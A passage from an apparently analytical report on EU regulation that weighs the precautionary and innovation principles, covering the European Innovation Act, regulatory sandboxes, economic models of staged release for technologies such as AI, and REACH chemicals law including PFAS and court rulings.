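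Reins and Ala-Lahti conclude that the innovation principle is unnecessary. In the documents they reviewed, it usually appears next to economic, social and environmental aims, which lawmakers must already balance under the treaty principle of sustainable development. They argue that the precautionary principle already covers innovation too, because it governs how new products reach the market. They would rather the EU applied its existing principles more strictly.

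They also worry that the innovation principle, which they consider superfluous, will tilt decisions towards competitiveness. Both claims can be true if the principle adds nothing to the law but changes what officials spend their time on, which is close to what Renda and Simonelli say in its favour. The main disagreement is about whether EU lawmakers have been neglecting innovation. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from the documents it obtained that industry had trouble proving to the Commission that regulation, or precaution in particular, holds innovation back. Evidence that it does would strengthen the case for the principle more than another mention in a policy paper.

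### The European Innovation Act

The planned European Innovation Act would have been an obvious place to make the innovation principle binding. In December 2024 the new research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, told the European Parliament that the act would "simplify and streamline our regulatory framework" (Science|Business, *Zaharieva sets out plans for a European Innovation Act*, 2024).

During 2025 and early 2026, governments and industry made more specific requests, many of which Evroux and Fuinhas list in *Boosting research and innovation in the EU*, a briefing for the European Parliament. National ministers wanted the act to include "unbureaucratic" rules on regulatory sandboxes across the Union. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited setting in which companies test new products, sometimes under relaxed rules. Germany and Italy also supported a sandbox framework, and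 DigitalEurope, a technology industry trade association, wanted more cross-border sandboxes. Others asked for easier access to finance or simpler digital rules.

Table.Media's *European Innovation Act* (2026) reported in March that negative opinions from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had delayed the proposal. The Commission published it on 9 September 2026.

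The act has two main parts. One is meant to help young companies borrow against patents and other intellectual property, which banks find hard to value. The EU's intellectual property office would run a voluntary valuation scheme and an online marketplace, and the Commission expects this to bring in an extra €10.2 billion of finance a year. The other would create common rules for public bodies that buy research and development. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act*, such purchases make up about 0.6 per cent of public procurement in the EU, compared with 3 to 5 per cent in other leading economies.

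Neither principle appears in these questions and answers or in the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om europeisk innovasjon* (2026). The Commission presents the act as a way to finance and buy innovation. Neither document suggests a general duty to assess how other laws affect innovation, which is what the companies wanted in 2013.

The act may restrict some innovators. Public buyers would normally have to reserve research contracts for bidders from the EU and certain partner countries, with at least half of the work done there. They could open a contract more widely if there were too few suitable bidders or the costs became disproportionate. Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar who coded all 366 rules in the proposal, objects to this preference in *The European Innovation Act, tested* (2026). He calls the act the first EU digital instrument that would exclude a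 firm because of who owns it, and compares the preference to a satirical petition from 1845 in which French candlemakers ask the state to block out the sun. An official who applied Tool #22 to the act would have to consider whether the preference keeps out the best ideas.

The Commission put sandboxes into a separate proposal for a Council recommendation, which would not bind member states. The proposal covers areas where EU laws such as the AI Act do not already provide for sandboxes. The Commission insists that sandboxes are not a way to deregulate, since any exemption is temporary and safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights stay in place. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, the legal scholar Nikita Divissenko (2026) describes the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, and welcomes it for that reason.

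Member states agreed on the recommendation within three months. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), they should set clear conditions for taking part, including who is eligible and who is liable for damage. They should also have procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm, and plan how a product will enter the market after the test.

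Clear conditions of entry may prevent some of the lawsuits that Reins and Ala-Lahti expect from such experiments. An excluded company may complain that its rival gained an unfair advantage, and a participating company may claim that the authority led it to expect favourable rules afterwards. Reins and Ala-Lahti also mention the danger that officials who work closely with a company for months may come to see the risks as the company does. Conditions of entry do less to prevent this.

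## When the two principles can be applied together

The Commission's guidelines and Tool #22 give officials little help in weighing a possible harm against lost innovation. Economists and decision theorists have worked on this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly without naming either principle. They ask how bad each possible mistake would be, what the regulator could learn before deciding, and whether the decision is reversible.

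### Two kinds of mistake

Regulators who decide before scientists agree may restrict a harmless product or allow a harmful one. For example, a product might bring benefits worth 10 and have a 10 per cent chance of also doing damage worth L. Society loses 10 if regulators restrict the product and it was safe, and is worse off by L minus 10 if they allow it and it was harmful.

A recent decision-theoretic model of AI regulation uses these two costs to fit both principles into one rule. It borrows from signal detection theory, which engineers used to decide when a blip on a radar screen should count as an aircraft. Regulators should restrict the product when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a harmful product than from a safe one. The factor they need is:

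(chance it is safe ÷ chance it is harmful) × (cost of restricting a safe product ÷ cost of allowing a harmful one)

In the example, this factor is 9 × 10 ÷ (L − 10). If L is 20, the factor is 9, so regulators need evidence that is nine times as likely to come from a harmful product as from a safe one before they restrict it. If L is 100, the factor is 1, and any evidence that leans towards harm is enough. If L is 1,000, the factor is 1/11, so they should restrict the product unless the evidence is eleven times as likely to come from a safe product as from a harmful one.

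Sometimes the possible harm from allowing a product and the benefits lost by restricting it are so unequal that no study feasible today would change the decision, so regulators have no reason to wait for one. If the possible harm dominates, they should restrict the product now, which is roughly what the mild Rio version of the precautionary principle recommends. If the lost benefits dominate, they should allow it now, which is a mild version of the innovation principle. In between, they should monitor the product and decide based on the evidence. Regulators can therefore hold both principles at once, because the two apply in different cases. When the available science is poor at telling safe products from harmful ones, even a small imbalance between possible harm and lost benefits is enough to justify restricting or allowing the product without waiting for more evidence.

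The strong versions of the two principles cannot be applied together. If no benefit can justify any risk to health, harm in effect has infinite weight and lost innovation can never count. A strong innovation principle, which requires lawmakers to prevent every negative effect on innovation, likewise leaves no room to consider risks to health. The 2013 wording of the innovation principle, "assessed and addressed", can be read as either mild or strong.

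The rule also works only for a specific measure. A mistaken ban and a mistaken warning label do different amounts of harm, so regulators can't ask whether precaution is justified in general. They must account for the risks of whatever replaces the product, too. When governments phased out the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes, some of which are powerful greenhouse gases.

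### What regulators gain by waiting

The discussion so far has assumed that regulators must decide once and for all. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions that people can postpone but not reverse, such as whether to develop a wilderness. Nobody can restore the wilderness once it is developed, but a developer refused permission today can still build next year. Refusing now keeps both choices open, and if people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, that is valuable even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists call this benefit option value.

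To see how large this gain is, suppose the product in the example yields 10 in each of two periods and again has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it causes a one-off loss of L. The harm shows in the first period of use, and the regulator then withdraws the product.

Full release yields 10 in the first period. There is a 90 per cent chance that the product is safe and yields another 10 in the second, which adds 9 on average. If the product is harmful, it causes a loss of L, so full release is worth 19 − 0.1L on average. A trial at one-tenth of the scale yields 1 in the first period and risks a tenth of the loss. Full release follows if the product is safe, so the trial is worth 10 − 0.01L on average. If regulators wait for research alone to show whether the product is harmful, they give up the first period's yield and keep the expected 9 from the second.

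All three options are worth 9 when L is 100. Full release is best when L is lower, and waiting is best when L is higher. The trial is never the single best option, because research supplies the same information without exposing anyone.

The ranking changes if the harm can be discovered only through use. Regulators who wait then learn nothing before the second period. Releasing the product in that period is worth 10 − 0.1L, so if L is above 100 they do better never to release it, which is worth 0.

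| Loss if harmful (L) | Full release | Trial, then release if safe | Wait, research reveals harm | Wait, only use reveals harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 9.5 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 500 | −31 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −81 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −181 | −10 | 9 | 0 |

The gap between the last two columns is the option value of waiting, which exists only if regulators learn something in the meantime. If they learn nothing, full release is best for losses up to 100, the trial is best for losses between 100 and 1,000, and keeping the product off the market is best for losses above 1,000.

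The example leaves out harms that build up over time and people's attitudes to risk. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) includes both. It compares two societies that face the same risk from an accumulating pollutant such as carbon dioxide, but only one expects scientists to learn more about the risk. That society might pollute less today, in case the findings are bad, or it might wait to cut pollution until it knows how large a cut is necessary.

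Gollier and colleagues found that whether the prospect of better science justifies cutting pollution early depends on how people's prudence compares with their risk aversion. Risk aversion is a dislike of gambles, and prudence is the tendency to save more when the future becomes less certain. In the cases where the researchers could derive a clear rule, the prospect of better science justifies early cuts only if prudence is at least twice as strong as risk aversion. In a standard formula for people's preferences, this requires a risk-aversion coefficient of no more than 1. Published estimates run from 0.1 to 100, so the prospect of better science may well be a reason to wait.

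Irreversibility favours caution. In one simulation, with a coefficient of 0.5, better information reduced early consumption of the polluting good from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when nobody could remove the pollutant later. With a coefficient of 2, better information and irreversibility had opposing effects, and the result was ambiguous. So irreversible damage is a stronger economic argument for precaution than uncertainty alone.

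### Learning from research and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied the logic of waiting to technologies such as generative AI that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case the sectors that have adopted it suffer damage and some can't switch back.

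Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. With those figures, 20 years without a disaster lower the estimate to about 8 per cent. A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss, which depends on the current chance of a disaster and the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt first. Adoption starts slowly and usually speeds up later.

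If half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology and damage is one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent. It takes almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent. A better technology should spread more slowly because its misuse does more damage, and because a short delay matters little when the long-run gains are very large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, a better technology should spread faster. The 20 per cent is also only a rough figure, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

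Companies would adopt AI faster than is best for society because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting in sectors where it does more harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on using the technology slows adoption in every sector but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox," in which sectors with low social damage may use the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than leaving companies alone if companies ignore part of the damage.

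The argument so far assumes that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which the chance of noticing a harm rises with the scale of use. If regulators can reverse adoption, learning by doing is always a reason to go faster. Even regulators who expect more harm than good in the first period should sometimes allow full use, because they can stop if the harm appears and continue if it does not. In the worked example, if no trial were possible, full release would be better than a permanent ban for losses up to 190, even though the first period is expected to do more harm than good when the loss is above 100.

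If adoption is irreversible, optimistic regulators should hold back somewhat in case they are wrong. Pessimistic regulators may want to allow a little use to find out whether they are wrong. Learning in the lab, by contrast, is never a reason to speed up adoption.

The right assumption for AI depends on the harm. Gans thinks that lab tests work when a product behaves in the lab as it does in the world, as with many medicines and building materials. They work less well when the harm comes from how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. A regulator of frontier AI could therefore reasonably require pre-release tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, and still need gradual release to learn how the model affects schools.

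A sandbox, in the ordinary sense of a supervised trial, is worth running only when use can reveal something that research can't, and when the trial is likely to reveal it. Suppose L is 500 and regulators mistakenly release harmful products that the trial misses. The trial must then catch about nine in ten harmful products to be worth more than a permanent ban. If the chance of detection equaled the scale of the trial, as in Gans's model, a trial at one-tenth scale would catch only one in ten.

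Sandbox operators also need a rough idea of what could go wrong. They can get one for an AI tool that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended list of uses, including criminal ones, and people can combine it with other tools. The signal detection model therefore justifies sandboxes for particular applications of a general-purpose model, but not for the general-purpose model itself.

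### Staged release

A trial followed by full release is the simplest form of staged release. Adding smaller early stages helps as long as they still reveal the harm. A trial at one-hundredth scale would remain worthwhile up to a loss of 9,100, compared with 1,000 for the one-tenth trial.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) provides a theory for multi-stage releases. In its model, people learn both by expanding a technology and by letting time pass, and no one can reverse an expansion. The regulator caps how far a company may expand in each period and adjusts this cap, called an adaptive speed limit, as new information arrives. The cap is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has.

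The company may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or loses less from failure than society does. Even so, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no scheme of taxes and rewards, however complicated, gives a better worst-case result than the simple cap. A company that stays below the cap usually has private reasons for worry, and since it is keener on the technology than society is, society should welcome its restraint. They also show that, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to abandon later.

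Expanding slowly can also give time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time and larger deployments are harder to make safe.

The theory requires a regulator that notices new information and can change the cap quickly. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build this capacity before the risks and benefits become unmistakable, because by then it will probably be too late to act proportionately. This is also an argument about option value. Without trained inspectors, for example, a government can't use the time that a slow release gives it.

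### Where the calculations break down

Every figure in the worked example depends on the 10 per cent chance of harm. Full release and waiting for research are worth the same when L equals 10 divided by that chance. An expert who puts the chance at 1 per cent would release the product for any loss up to 1,000, while one who puts it at 30 per cent would release it only up to about 33. They disagree about every loss in between, and for a new kind of AI model there may be no past cases to settle the matter. The speed limit protects a regulator who does not know what the company knows, but the regulator still has to start with some probability that the technology is dangerous.

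When the possible loss is catastrophic, a small error in the estimated probability of harm can change which option is best. If L is a billion, full release beats waiting only when the chance of harm is below one in a hundred million, and no safety test could establish that. Applying this reasoning to every option runs into Sunstein's objection, because doing without a technology may also carry a remote chance of catastrophe. Regulators could ignore risks below a fixed probability, but a sensible cut-off also depends on the size of the loss and the quality of the evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman add that the form of the damage matters a great deal when people are risk averse. Extinction also leaves no second period in which to use what has been learned.

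The trial in the example risks only a tenth of the loss because it has a tenth of the users. Some harms don't shrink with the number of users. If criminals steal a model during a trial, or a dangerous organism escapes from one, the whole loss may occur. The trial is then worth 10 − 0.1L, which is always 9 less than full release, because it carries the full risk but provides only a tenth of the first period's benefit.

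Other harms do not show up in a trial because they appear only at large scale or after a long time. *The PP and innovation*, an OECD chapter on precaution, imagines a modern regulator who has to approve the first steam engine. It recommends considering options beyond banning or allowing the engine, such as running small pilots or authorising it and reviewing its effects regularly. Pilots would have taught the regulator a good deal about exploding boilers and smoke, but nothing about global warming, which depends on what the whole world burns over a century or more. Regular reviews might have detected the warming, but only after whole economies had come to depend on coal.

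The sums also add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. If the company keeps all the benefits and pays only a tenth of the damage, full release is worth 19 − 0.01L to the company. It will then prefer release to waiting whenever L is below 1,000, which is ten times the level at which society should wait. A tax or liability rule can correct the company's incentive, but it doesn't necessarily compensate the people harmed. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global. Similarly, a country that delays a risky AI model gives up the benefits at home, while much of the added safety goes to people elsewhere.

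## Chemicals: protection and competitiveness in one law

The economic models of precaution assume a regulator who knows roughly how likely a harm is and what a restriction would cost. When the EU adopted REACH, its main chemicals law, in December 2006, officials had neither figure for most of the substances on the market. Under the earlier rules, companies did not normally have to test the roughly 100,000 chemicals already on sale in 1981, but they had to notify the authorities of new ones and test them once volumes reached 10 kilograms a year. These rules therefore left people exposed to untested substances and discouraged the invention of better ones.

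REACH stands for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. It applies the same requirements to old and new substances, mostly from one tonne a year, and this equal treatment plausibly helps both safety and innovation. The two aims conflict later, when officials have to decide about a substance that is useful but possibly harmful.

### The purpose in Article 1

Article 1 of REACH, as consolidated in September 2025, sets out the law's purpose in one sentence (European Union, 2025). The law is meant to ensure "a high level of protection of human health and the environment", partly by promoting alternative ways of assessing hazards, and "the free circulation of substances on the internal market while enhancing competitiveness and innovation". Under the article's third paragraph, companies must ensure that the substances they make, sell or use do not harm people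 or the environment, and the law's provisions "are underpinned by the precautionary principle".

Precaution and innovation therefore both appear in a binding article, but the article does not rank them. "While" could mean that officials should promote innovation alongside protection, or only as far as protection allows. The lawmakers also adopted REACH under their power to harmonise the internal market rather than the treaty article on the environment, so a lawyer for industry could argue that trade was the main purpose.

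The Court of Justice dealt with this question on 7 July 2009 in *S.P.C.M.* (C-558/07). The chemical company S.P.C.M. and three others objected to a rule on monomers, the small molecules that manufacturers link together to make polymers such as plastics. REACH exempts polymers from registration, but an importer must register a polymer's monomers if they make up at least 2 per cent of the polymer's weight and amount to at least a tonne a year. The companies thought this pointless, because the monomers in a finished polymer have already reacted. They also thought it unfair to importers, whose foreign suppliers may keep their recipes secret.

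The judges cited all the aims in Article 1 and held that the main purpose of this duty was to protect health and the environment. They upheld the rule and found that it also served fair competition, because polymer makers in the EU have to register the same monomers. Since protection and fair competition both supported the rule, the case is weaker authority than it looks for what should happen when they conflict.

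The conflicts arise at different steps, and the burden of proof changes from one to the next.

| Step | Who has to show what | How competitiveness or innovation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company supplies data and, from 10 tonnes a year, assesses safety | Small quantities and research are exempt |
| Evaluation | The authority gives grounds for concern, and the company then pays for further tests | The company can comment and appeal |
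| Authorisation | The company shows that it controls the risk, or that the benefits are greater and no suitable alternative exists | Jobs, profits and useful products count as benefits |
| Restriction | The authority shows an unacceptable risk | Officials consider costs and alternatives, and may grant exemptions |

### Registration and evaluation

Article 5, *No data, no market* (2006), prohibits anyone from making a substance in the EU or putting it on the market without the required registration. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must send a file on its properties and uses to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The law requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, because larger volumes usually mean more exposure and more revenue to pay for tests.

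The agency checks that the file is complete but does not approve the substance. A chemical maker only has to document its own conclusion that people can use the product safely, whereas a pesticide maker has to convince the authorities before the first sale. The "no data, no market" rule therefore shifts the burden of proof much less than its name suggests.

The law is less strict about research and development. A laboratory that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions does not have to register it. A company developing a product or process can notify the agency and work with larger quantities for five years without registering them, and the agency may add up to five more years, or ten for medicines. Scientific research is also exempt from the rules on authorisation and restriction. These exemptions work like the small trial in the earlier calculations, though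 less well for a chemical that stays in the environment after the trial ends.

In the evaluation step, the agency examines a sample of the files in detail. The law originally required it to check at least 5 per cent in each tonnage band, and the Commission raised the minimum to 20 per cent in 2020. National authorities also examine substances they suspect of posing a risk. Either procedure can lead to an order for more tests.

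By the last deadline for older chemicals, in May 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. The results are poor for PFAS, a family of about 10,000 synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and break down extremely slowly. Manufacturers make or use more than 1,400 of them, in products from raincoats to semiconductors. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found in *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026) that EU law had not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS, and that "no data, no market" had largely remained theory for this family.

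The law's design probably explains some of this gap. Companies can sell a PFAS in small quantities without registering it, and polymers, which include many PFAS, are also exempt. Both exemptions spare companies the cost of tests, so the public learns least about the substances that the law regulates most lightly.

### Authorisation: the company has to make the case

Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, damage fertility or build up in living things. The agency puts them on a candidate list. The Commission then moves some to a second list with a "sunset date", after which nobody may use them without permission.

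The authorisation part of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the official name of REACH, states its own aims in Article 55. It puts "the good functioning of the internal market" first and the control of risks after the word "while", the reverse of the order in Article 1. Another aim is for companies to gradually replace the substances it covers with alternatives where that is economically and technically viable. Authorisation is nonetheless the strictest step in the law, so the order in which lawmakers list their aims is evidently a poor guide to how strict the rules are.

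A company can obtain permission by showing that it adequately controls the risk. For most cancer-causing substances without a known safe dose, it must instead show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Two expert committees advise on the application. The Committee for Risk Assessment estimates the harm, such as the number of extra cancer cases among workers. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis puts a money value on those cases, compares that value with the profits, jobs and products that would be lost if permission were refused, and examines the alternatives. The Commission decides after officials from the member states vote.

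Innovation can weigh for or against the applicant under this test. The applicant may need the substance to make an advanced product, but a rival may have spent years developing a safer substitute that nobody will buy until the original leaves the market.

This happened with lead chromates, bright yellow and red pigments that can cause cancer and harm unborn children. In September 2016 the Commission allowed the company DCC Maastricht to keep supplying two of them for paints and plastics, although other manufacturers had said that substitutes were available. The Commission required that customers use the pigments only where nothing else performed as well. Sweden challenged the decision, and the General Court annulled it on 7 March 2019. The court reasoned that the Commission would not have needed this condition if it had established that no alternative existed. An applicant has to prove that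 there is no suitable alternative, and loses if real doubt remains. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal on 25 February 2021.

The European Parliament brought a similar case about chromium trioxide, a carcinogen that factories use to plate metal. The Commission had granted a group of suppliers an authorisation that covered a large number of customers' workplaces. The Committee for Risk Assessment had reported serious gaps in the data on how much workers inhaled. On 20 April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the authorisation for several uses, because the Commission could not weigh benefits against a risk it had not properly determined. The Court kept the authorisation in force for up to a year so that factories did not have to stop at once.

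In both cases the Commission had leaned towards continued production, and the judges stopped it without weighing jobs against cancer cases themselves. They enforced the burden of proof, because officials had resolved doubts in favour of the applicant when the law required them to favour the public.

The Commission has since asked the agency to prepare a general restriction on chromium(VI), the toxic form of chromium in these plating baths, to replace the individual permissions. Both committees support it, according to *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal* (Szombathy, 2026). A restriction would cover every workplace at once and save companies and officials hundreds of applications. It would also remove the user's burden of proving that no alternative exists.

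### When the authority has to make the case

In a restriction procedure, a member state, or the agency at the Commission's request, compiles a file to show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk that needs EU-wide action. The risk committee then has nine months to give an opinion, and the socio-economic committee has twelve. The Commission must consider costs and alternatives. It may skip the committees for consumer products containing substances that cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. The Commission has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, and 6 more are in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

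Disputes under two neighbouring laws show how well the authorities' evidence holds up in court. The objective clause of the pesticide regulation pairs protection with better farm production and does not mention innovation. A recital gives protection priority when authorities approve products. Under this law the Commission restricted the neonicotinoids clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, three insecticides it had approved some years earlier.

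In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority reported that some uses of three neonicotinoid insecticides posed high risks to honeybees and that the data had many gaps. According to an industry-funded study, losing the insecticides could cost the EU up to €17 billion over five years. In April, 15 governments voted for restrictions, 8 voted against and 4 abstained. Neither side had a qualified majority, so the Commission decided alone and banned the insecticides from crops that attract bees, starting in December 2013.

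Bayer and Syngenta lost their case in the General Court on 17 May 2018. The Commission already had the governments' support for a ban on all outdoor use, which it adopted that month. Only Bayer appealed. In C-499/18 P, decided on 6 May 2021, the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission could reopen an approval when new studies raised concerns, without waiting until scientists were certain about the extent of the risk.

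On the day Bayer lost in the General Court, BASF won most of its case over fipronil, another insecticide that is dangerous to bees. The Commission had restricted fipronil without assessing the consequences of acting and of not acting, an assessment its own 2000 guidelines require. So the Commission must make this comparison, but the duty is mainly procedural, and officials who make it may still put bees before farm income.

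Governments then weakened the ban by using a clause that lets them permit a pesticide in an emergency. Belgium, for example, used it for sugar beet seeds coated with neonicotinoids. In January 2023 the Court of Justice held that states may not use the clause for treated seeds that the EU has expressly prohibited. Decisions on other pesticides have slowed. The campaign group PAN Europe complains in *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) that the officials' meetings had been at a standstill for over a year, apart from a ban on buprofezin in September. PAN Europe often sues the Commission and wants more bans, so its account of the delay is one-sided.

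The EU assessed titanium dioxide, the white pigment in many paints, under its law on classification and labelling. This law is based on hazard, so officials consider whether a substance can cause cancer but not the costs of classifying it. In 2016 the French health agency proposed classifying the pigment as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The risk committee preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, and the Commission adopted that category in 2019 for certain fine powders.

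Manufacturers and users sued, and in November 2022 the General Court found a manifest error in the handling of a key scientific study. France and the Commission appealed and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), a press release on the judgment of 1 August 2025, explains why. The study depended on how densely the particles pack when they clump together. The Court of Justice agreed with France and the Commission that the General Court should not have ruled on whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment, which judges may not carry out themselves. But the General Court had been right that the committee left out relevant factors, and that was enough to annul the classification.

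The *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in December, confirmed that the classification no longer applies. The case had taken nine years. The manufacturers had an obvious commercial interest, but they won on the quality of the science, and the judges did not find that the powder is safe. A gap in the scientific assessment defeated the classification, whereas in *Pfizer* the judges had excused the lack of an independent assessment. A regulator who bears the burden of proof would therefore be unwise to rely on *Pfizer*.

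### The PFAS restriction

The auditors found that the EU takes five years on average to restrict a single PFAS, and that companies often replace the banned substance with another PFAS. Officials then have to start again. This resembles the model in which a regulator learns only from use, except that what the regulator learns about one substance does not legally carry over to the next.

National authorities in five countries tried to break this cycle by proposing to restrict the whole family at once. They announced their intention in July 2021 and submitted the proposal in 2023. It gave most users 18 months to stop, and users without alternatives another five or twelve years to develop them.

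The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, as Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026) reports. REACH allows twelve months for this, but the committee took more than three and a half years from receiving the file. It supports a ban with specific exemptions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026). Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that new legislation is due in early 2027.

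One drawback of the broad approach is that nobody has started another EU procedure against a PFAS since the five countries made their proposal. Meanwhile, some member states have introduced stricter national rules, which split the market that REACH should keep open. Enforcement is weak too. In a survey by the European Court of Auditors, a third of the 27 member states had carried out no targeted PFAS checks under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025. The Court wants the Commission to speed up the decision by 2027 and streamline the procedures by 2029.

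PFAS come close to the kind of case where economists see the strongest argument for early action. They accumulate and are hard to remove, and research has linked exposure to cancer and reduced fertility. No court had to choose between protection and competitiveness for PFAS. Users kept the benefits during the years of assessment, while exposure continued.

### What REACH costs and what it yields

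In 2003 the Commission estimated that REACH would cost the chemical industry €2.3 billion directly over eleven years. It put the total, including costs to industries that buy chemicals, at €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion. It estimated health benefits of about €50 billion over thirty years by assuming that the law would reduce the total burden of disease by 0.1 per cent. If the true reduction were a tenth of that, the benefits would be about €5 billion, close to the upper estimate of the costs. In a 2018 review, the Commission estimated potential benefits for health and the environment of around €100 billion over 25 to 30 years.

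These figures favour the law, but there is much more evidence for the costs, which companies can read from their invoices, than for the benefits. Neither document includes a monetary estimate for the products that companies abandoned or the substitutes they developed because of REACH. The auditors' PFAS report does not help, because the audit did not cover the economic effects of restrictions. An official applying Tool #22, the Commission's checklist on innovation, to REACH could therefore fill in the compliance costs but would have to guess at the effect on inventions.

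### The revision that the Commission dropped

In October 2020 the Commission published a chemicals strategy that promised better protection from dangerous substances, a phase-out of PFAS except for essential uses, and support for safer chemicals. The strategy also announced a revision of REACH. The Commission postponed the revision several times and finished a first version in September 2025, which the Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected on 26 September. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not present a proposal.

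National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that a duty to register polymers and changes to the registration and authorisation procedures no longer seem to be under consideration. Registering polymers would have closed one of the gaps in the regulation of PFAS. The Commission may still ask for more data on substances sold in small volumes, because it can do so by amending the annexes of REACH without new legislation.

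Commissioner Roswall gave an economic reason, saying that opening the law "would not be helpful" when industry needs "certainty and predictability" (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). The German chemical industry association VCI welcomed the decision and called for less bureaucracy and more trust in innovation. According to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory had counted 93 meetings between the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society. The count is evidence of access but doesn't establish what changed the Commission's mind. Member states, especially Germany, had also pressed for the change of course.

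The shelved proposal was also meant to simplify procedures that companies find burdensome, and those procedures remain. Lead chromates and chromium trioxide would still face the same strict test. Calling this deregulation would therefore be too simple. But most substances on the market have never had to pass that test, so a company that already sells one gains more from leaving the law alone than the maker of an untested rival substance or the people exposed to both.

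Competitiveness has thus prevailed more clearly in the reform of the law than in decisions under it. In a dispute over a single substance, a company or government can go to court, and judges will hold the Commission to the burden of proof that lawmakers chose. But nobody can effectively sue the Commission for not proposing a law, and the treaty's commitment to precaution leaves the timing of new legislation to politicians. They can delay it for the sake of "certainty and predictability" without having to show that this outweighs the harm.

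Changes through the annexes could tighten or loosen the rules. National Law Review notes that the Commission used such a change to add new hazard classes to the classification law, with large effects on companies. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) describes a proposal from chemists who want regulators to account for mixtures, because combined exposure can be too high even if each chemical stays within its own limit. EUbusiness' *EU reaches deal to simplify rules for the chemicals sector* (2026) reported in June that Parliament and the Council had reached a provisional deal to simplify the classification, packaging and labelling rules.

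### A new mandate for the agency

The Commission did propose one related law in July 2025, a separate regulation for the chemicals agency, which now has tasks under several laws besides REACH. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) contains the compromise text that the Danish presidency put to the member states that December as a basis for talks with Parliament.

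Under Recital 9 of this text, the agency should help to carry out EU chemicals law in order to achieve a high level of protection, an efficient internal market and consistent rules, "while enhancing competitiveness and innovation". The phrase comes almost unchanged from Article 1 of REACH, where it describes the purpose of the whole law, which the Commission, the governments and the courts all apply. The recital uses it to describe the agency's own work.

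This falls short of a dual mandate. The recital is not binding, the agency would have no programme to promote chemicals, and the Commission would still take the main decisions. The text also keeps the estimates of harm and costs in separate committees, requires members to declare their interests every year, and bars candidates if there are reasonable grounds to believe they have a conflict of interest.

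Staffing the committees may be harder. The Commission wanted each government to nominate two candidates for each of the two expert committees, but smaller states said they did not have enough specialists. The compromise requires one per committee, and the agency must help find candidates if a government asks.

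## Genetically modified organisms: strict approval, then a lighter track

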